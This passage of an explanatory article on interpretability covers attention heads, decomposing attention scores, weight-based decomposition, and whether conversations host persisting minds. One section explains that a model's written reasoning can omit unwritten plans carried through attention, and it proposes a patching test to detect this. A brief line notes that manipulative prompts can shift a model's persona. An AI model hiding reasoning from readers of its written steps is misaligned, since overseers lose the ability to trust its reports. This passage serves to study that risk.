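In the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads seem to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for aunts' and uncles' names from the keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. This goes beyond the textbook account of an induction head, which matches only the preceding token. When the text contained "Aunt Mary Sue", features for "Mary" matched features for the token after "Mary", and features for aunts' and uncles' names matched each other.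 The two matches contributed separately to the same attention scores.

### Limits of decomposing attention scores

The method explains attention scores rather than whole attention patterns, and it omits some of what determines those scores. For example, in models that rotate queries and keys, the features do not represent the effect of distance between tokens. Kamath and colleagues did not settle how the model would choose between two aunts with different names, where the more recently mentioned aunt might be the better guess.

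In the multiple-choice example, the features that drew the heads to option B came partly from "1945" and partly from the question, but the rest of their origin was untraceable because of error nodes. Explaining why a head attended somewhere therefore raises the question of where the features in its query and key came from. Tracing them back ends at layer 1 at the latest, because layer 1 forms its queries and keys from embeddings and positions alone, but each step to an earlier layer can involve more heads.

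The researchers also had to intervene broadly, changing the keys of roughly 3 to 10% of all heads to stop the model from repeating "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, so they suspect that other heads compensate by attending to "Sally" when the usual ones stop. Describing the stream with a new set of features at every layer creates another limitation, because links that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study.

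In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) also try to explain why heads attend to particular tokens. They look for low-dimensional features that components write into the states at some positions and that heads then use to determine where they attend.

### Is a head the right unit?

All these explanations assign functions to heads. Luger and colleagues examined how heads behave on a wide range of text and found that a head's function on one task rarely matches what it does elsewhere.

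One early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was already known to help measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to an earlier one. It also attends from the end of a split word to its beginning, as from "ability" to "interpret", and from the last three digits of a year to the first digit. These three behaviours account for most of the examples the researchers saw. Ablating the head would remove all three, so the damage on ordinary text would be a poor measure of how much the model relies on it to measure line widths.

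Even a correct label for a head can lead to wrong predictions. The tokenizer splits all years from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, but the head attends strongly only up to 1986. The researchers found this limit by testing one year after another. Neither the attention patterns nor the decomposition of the scores had suggested it.

One head in the middle layers helps select the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. Across different tasks, it seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant and is about to mention. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general behaviour, but they haven't described it precisely enough to test.

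*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides a model by its weights instead of its heads. It writes the weight matrices as sums of subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Training the decomposition favours subcomponents that each matter on few texts, so that only a few matter on any given text. It also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when an adversarial procedure removes the most damaging combination of the supposedly unimportant ones.

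A piece of the query weights can contribute to several heads at once. If subcomponent c reads the direction V_c and adds U_c^h to the query of head h, the score for head h becomes

s_ij^h = Σ_c Σ_d (V_c · x_i) (U_c^h · R U_d^h) (V_d · x_j)

up to a constant factor, where d runs over the pieces of the key weights and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. Each pair of a query piece and a key piece has its own term in every head.

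Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. One of its heads gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. But other heads in the same layer also attend to recent tokens. In several of these heads, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent interact strongly at short distances. The query subcomponent matters on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%.

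When the researchers ablated the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on the average pattern. However, the query subcomponent also combines with a different key subcomponent, active mostly at punctuation and line breaks, to direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. For a more specific test, the researchers therefore removed only its interaction with the first key subcomponent from the attention scores. On the prompts they examined, this eliminated attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had shown it to a moderate or strong degree.

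The heads share a rule for where to attend, but they seem to move different information. The overlap between the directions they read was about what would be expected by chance, or slightly lower, which Bushnaq and colleagues describe as weak evidence. Each head can move only a small part of a state, so several heads with the same rule could move more of the previous token's state than one could. The ablations measured attention rather than predictions, in a model much smaller than the models people use, so they do not show how much the shared rule matters for the model's output.

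Luger and colleagues suspect that larger models also spread some features over many heads, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. Such an example would be a behaviour that is hard to make out in any single head and becomes clear only when several are considered together. Attention to recent tokens does not clearly qualify, because it is already visible in one head. The two papers can both be right, because heads can share the weights that direct their attention even if each head can be partly understood on its own.

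Other methods replace the heads in a layer with a larger set of simpler units, each of which writes in a single direction. This could separate a head's unrelated behaviours and bring together a behaviour that is spread over several heads. But a head that copies many different tokens has to write in many directions, so these methods divide copying into many units even if it is a single behaviour. Luger and colleagues propose testing the line-width head more directly, by looking for three simpler heads that each reproduce one of its behaviours and together reproduce the original head, but nobody has done this yet.

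### Written reasoning is not the only channel

Readers cannot safely treat the reasoning a model writes before its answer as a full record of what the answer depends on. At every later position, attention heads can read the internal states at earlier positions, and these states can contain information that the words do not express.

*Where is the Mind?* describes an example from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. As Claude wrote the line, attention heads carried this feature to later positions, where it favoured words that would lead up to "rabbit". A reader could not have found this plan in the text up to "His hunger was".

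If the written reasoning does not mention a plan or an intermediate result, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model did not use one. This does not mean that the model has a separate memory, because its internal states depend only on the text and the weights. If a service moves a conversation to another machine, it usually discards the stored keys and values and recomputes them from the transcript, which produces almost the same states. The internal states can therefore hold results of computation that are not in the text, but no new facts about the conversation.

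The written steps may still contribute to the answer. If a task needs more successive steps than the model has layers, the tokens have to carry some of the intermediate results, though not necessarily in a form that a reader would understand.

The size of the channel is also weak evidence of how a model uses it. *Where is the Mind?* counts 64,000 connections in Llama 3 70B from 100 earlier positions to the next prediction, each carrying 128 numbers. This count measures capacity, and many of these connections may carry almost no information, since heads often put most of their attention on attention sinks.

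A researcher could test whether a particular answer relied on unwritten content by giving the model the same written reasoning after two different questions, then patching the states at the reasoning from one run into the other. Because the words would be identical in both runs, a changed answer would mean that later positions had used something in those states that the words did not express. The rhyme example shows that such content can guide a model's writing, but a plan for one line of verse does not show how often it shapes the answers to longer problems.

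### Routing as evidence of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use research on circuits to argue that language models do more than continue familiar word patterns. They treat understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels. A model understands a concept when it connects different descriptions of the same thing. It understands the state of the world when it connects concepts into facts and tracks changes. It understands a principle when a compact circuit links many facts that it would otherwise have to memorise.

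Attention heads bring in context. If "water", "mud" and "fish" appear near "bank", heads can transfer information from those words to "bank" and so favour the riverbank sense.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that to represent something, a feature must both correlate with it and help cause the model's behaviour in a way that explains why the model succeeds at its task. They acknowledge that correlation alone is not enough, because any system that predicts text well will contain variables that correlate with things in the world. A feature that is active whenever a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge need not be about the bridge. As evidence that features can play a causal role, they cite an experiment in which researchers set Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, and the model claimed to be the bridge.

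Such an extreme setting shows that the feature can affect the output, but not what it does at normal strength. A traced route is better evidence of its normal role, because it follows a state that the model used in an ordinary run. Routing alone is still not enough to show understanding, since an induction circuit also finds and copies tokens in a random sequence, where there is nothing to understand.

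The banana example supports the argument more firmly, because the heads' attention depends on whether a colour fits an object. But related heads responded to whether a sum was correct, with no clear sign that the model had calculated it. Beckmann and Queloz can accept this, since they expect models to combine simple heuristics with deeper mechanisms. They then have to make their case separately for each mechanism. They also need the premise that grasping connections amounts to understanding. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness, for example, could accept all the circuit findings and still reject the conclusion.

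### Which processes belong to one mind

In *Where is the Mind?*, Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin use skip connections and attention heads to consider which processes belong to the same mind, if language models have minds or states enough like mental ones for the question to make sense. One machine may handle many conversations at once, and a single conversation may move between machines.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that nothing in a conversation lasts long enough to be a persisting mind. In his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one run of the model to the next, which is too little. He calls the apparent conversation partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion".

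Beckmann and Butlin reply that he overlooks attention. The residual stream builds up a single prediction, but attention heads connect that prediction to the internal states that produced earlier predictions. Some of these states resemble beliefs or intentions, such as the plan to end a line with "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation regardless of which machines it runs on, is the best of the candidates philosophers had already proposed.

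David Chalmers prefers a broader unit, the thread, which continues even if the service switches to a different model partway through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin instead count the switch as one mind replacing another, because the new model can't use the old one's keys and values. It has to process the transcript again with its own weights, and may form different plans. If the switch came after "His hunger", for example, the new model might continue with "grew into a lifelong habit".

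Behaviour is a problem for the virtual instance too, because a manipulative prompt can make a model act like a different character within one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates that also take the model's persona into account, and they do not choose among the three.

A harder problem arises when a conversation moves to another machine running the same model. If the service rebuilds the keys and values from the transcript, no internal state passes directly from the old machine to the new one. Beckmann and Butlin say this could count as either a single instance whose states are periodically reconstructed or a series of instances. If reconstruction is enough for a mind to continue, its continuity depends on the transcript and the weights, the two links that Birch considers too thin. If a direct connection through attention is necessary, moving a conversation between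 machines could end one mind and start another, even though the model would write essentially the same words.
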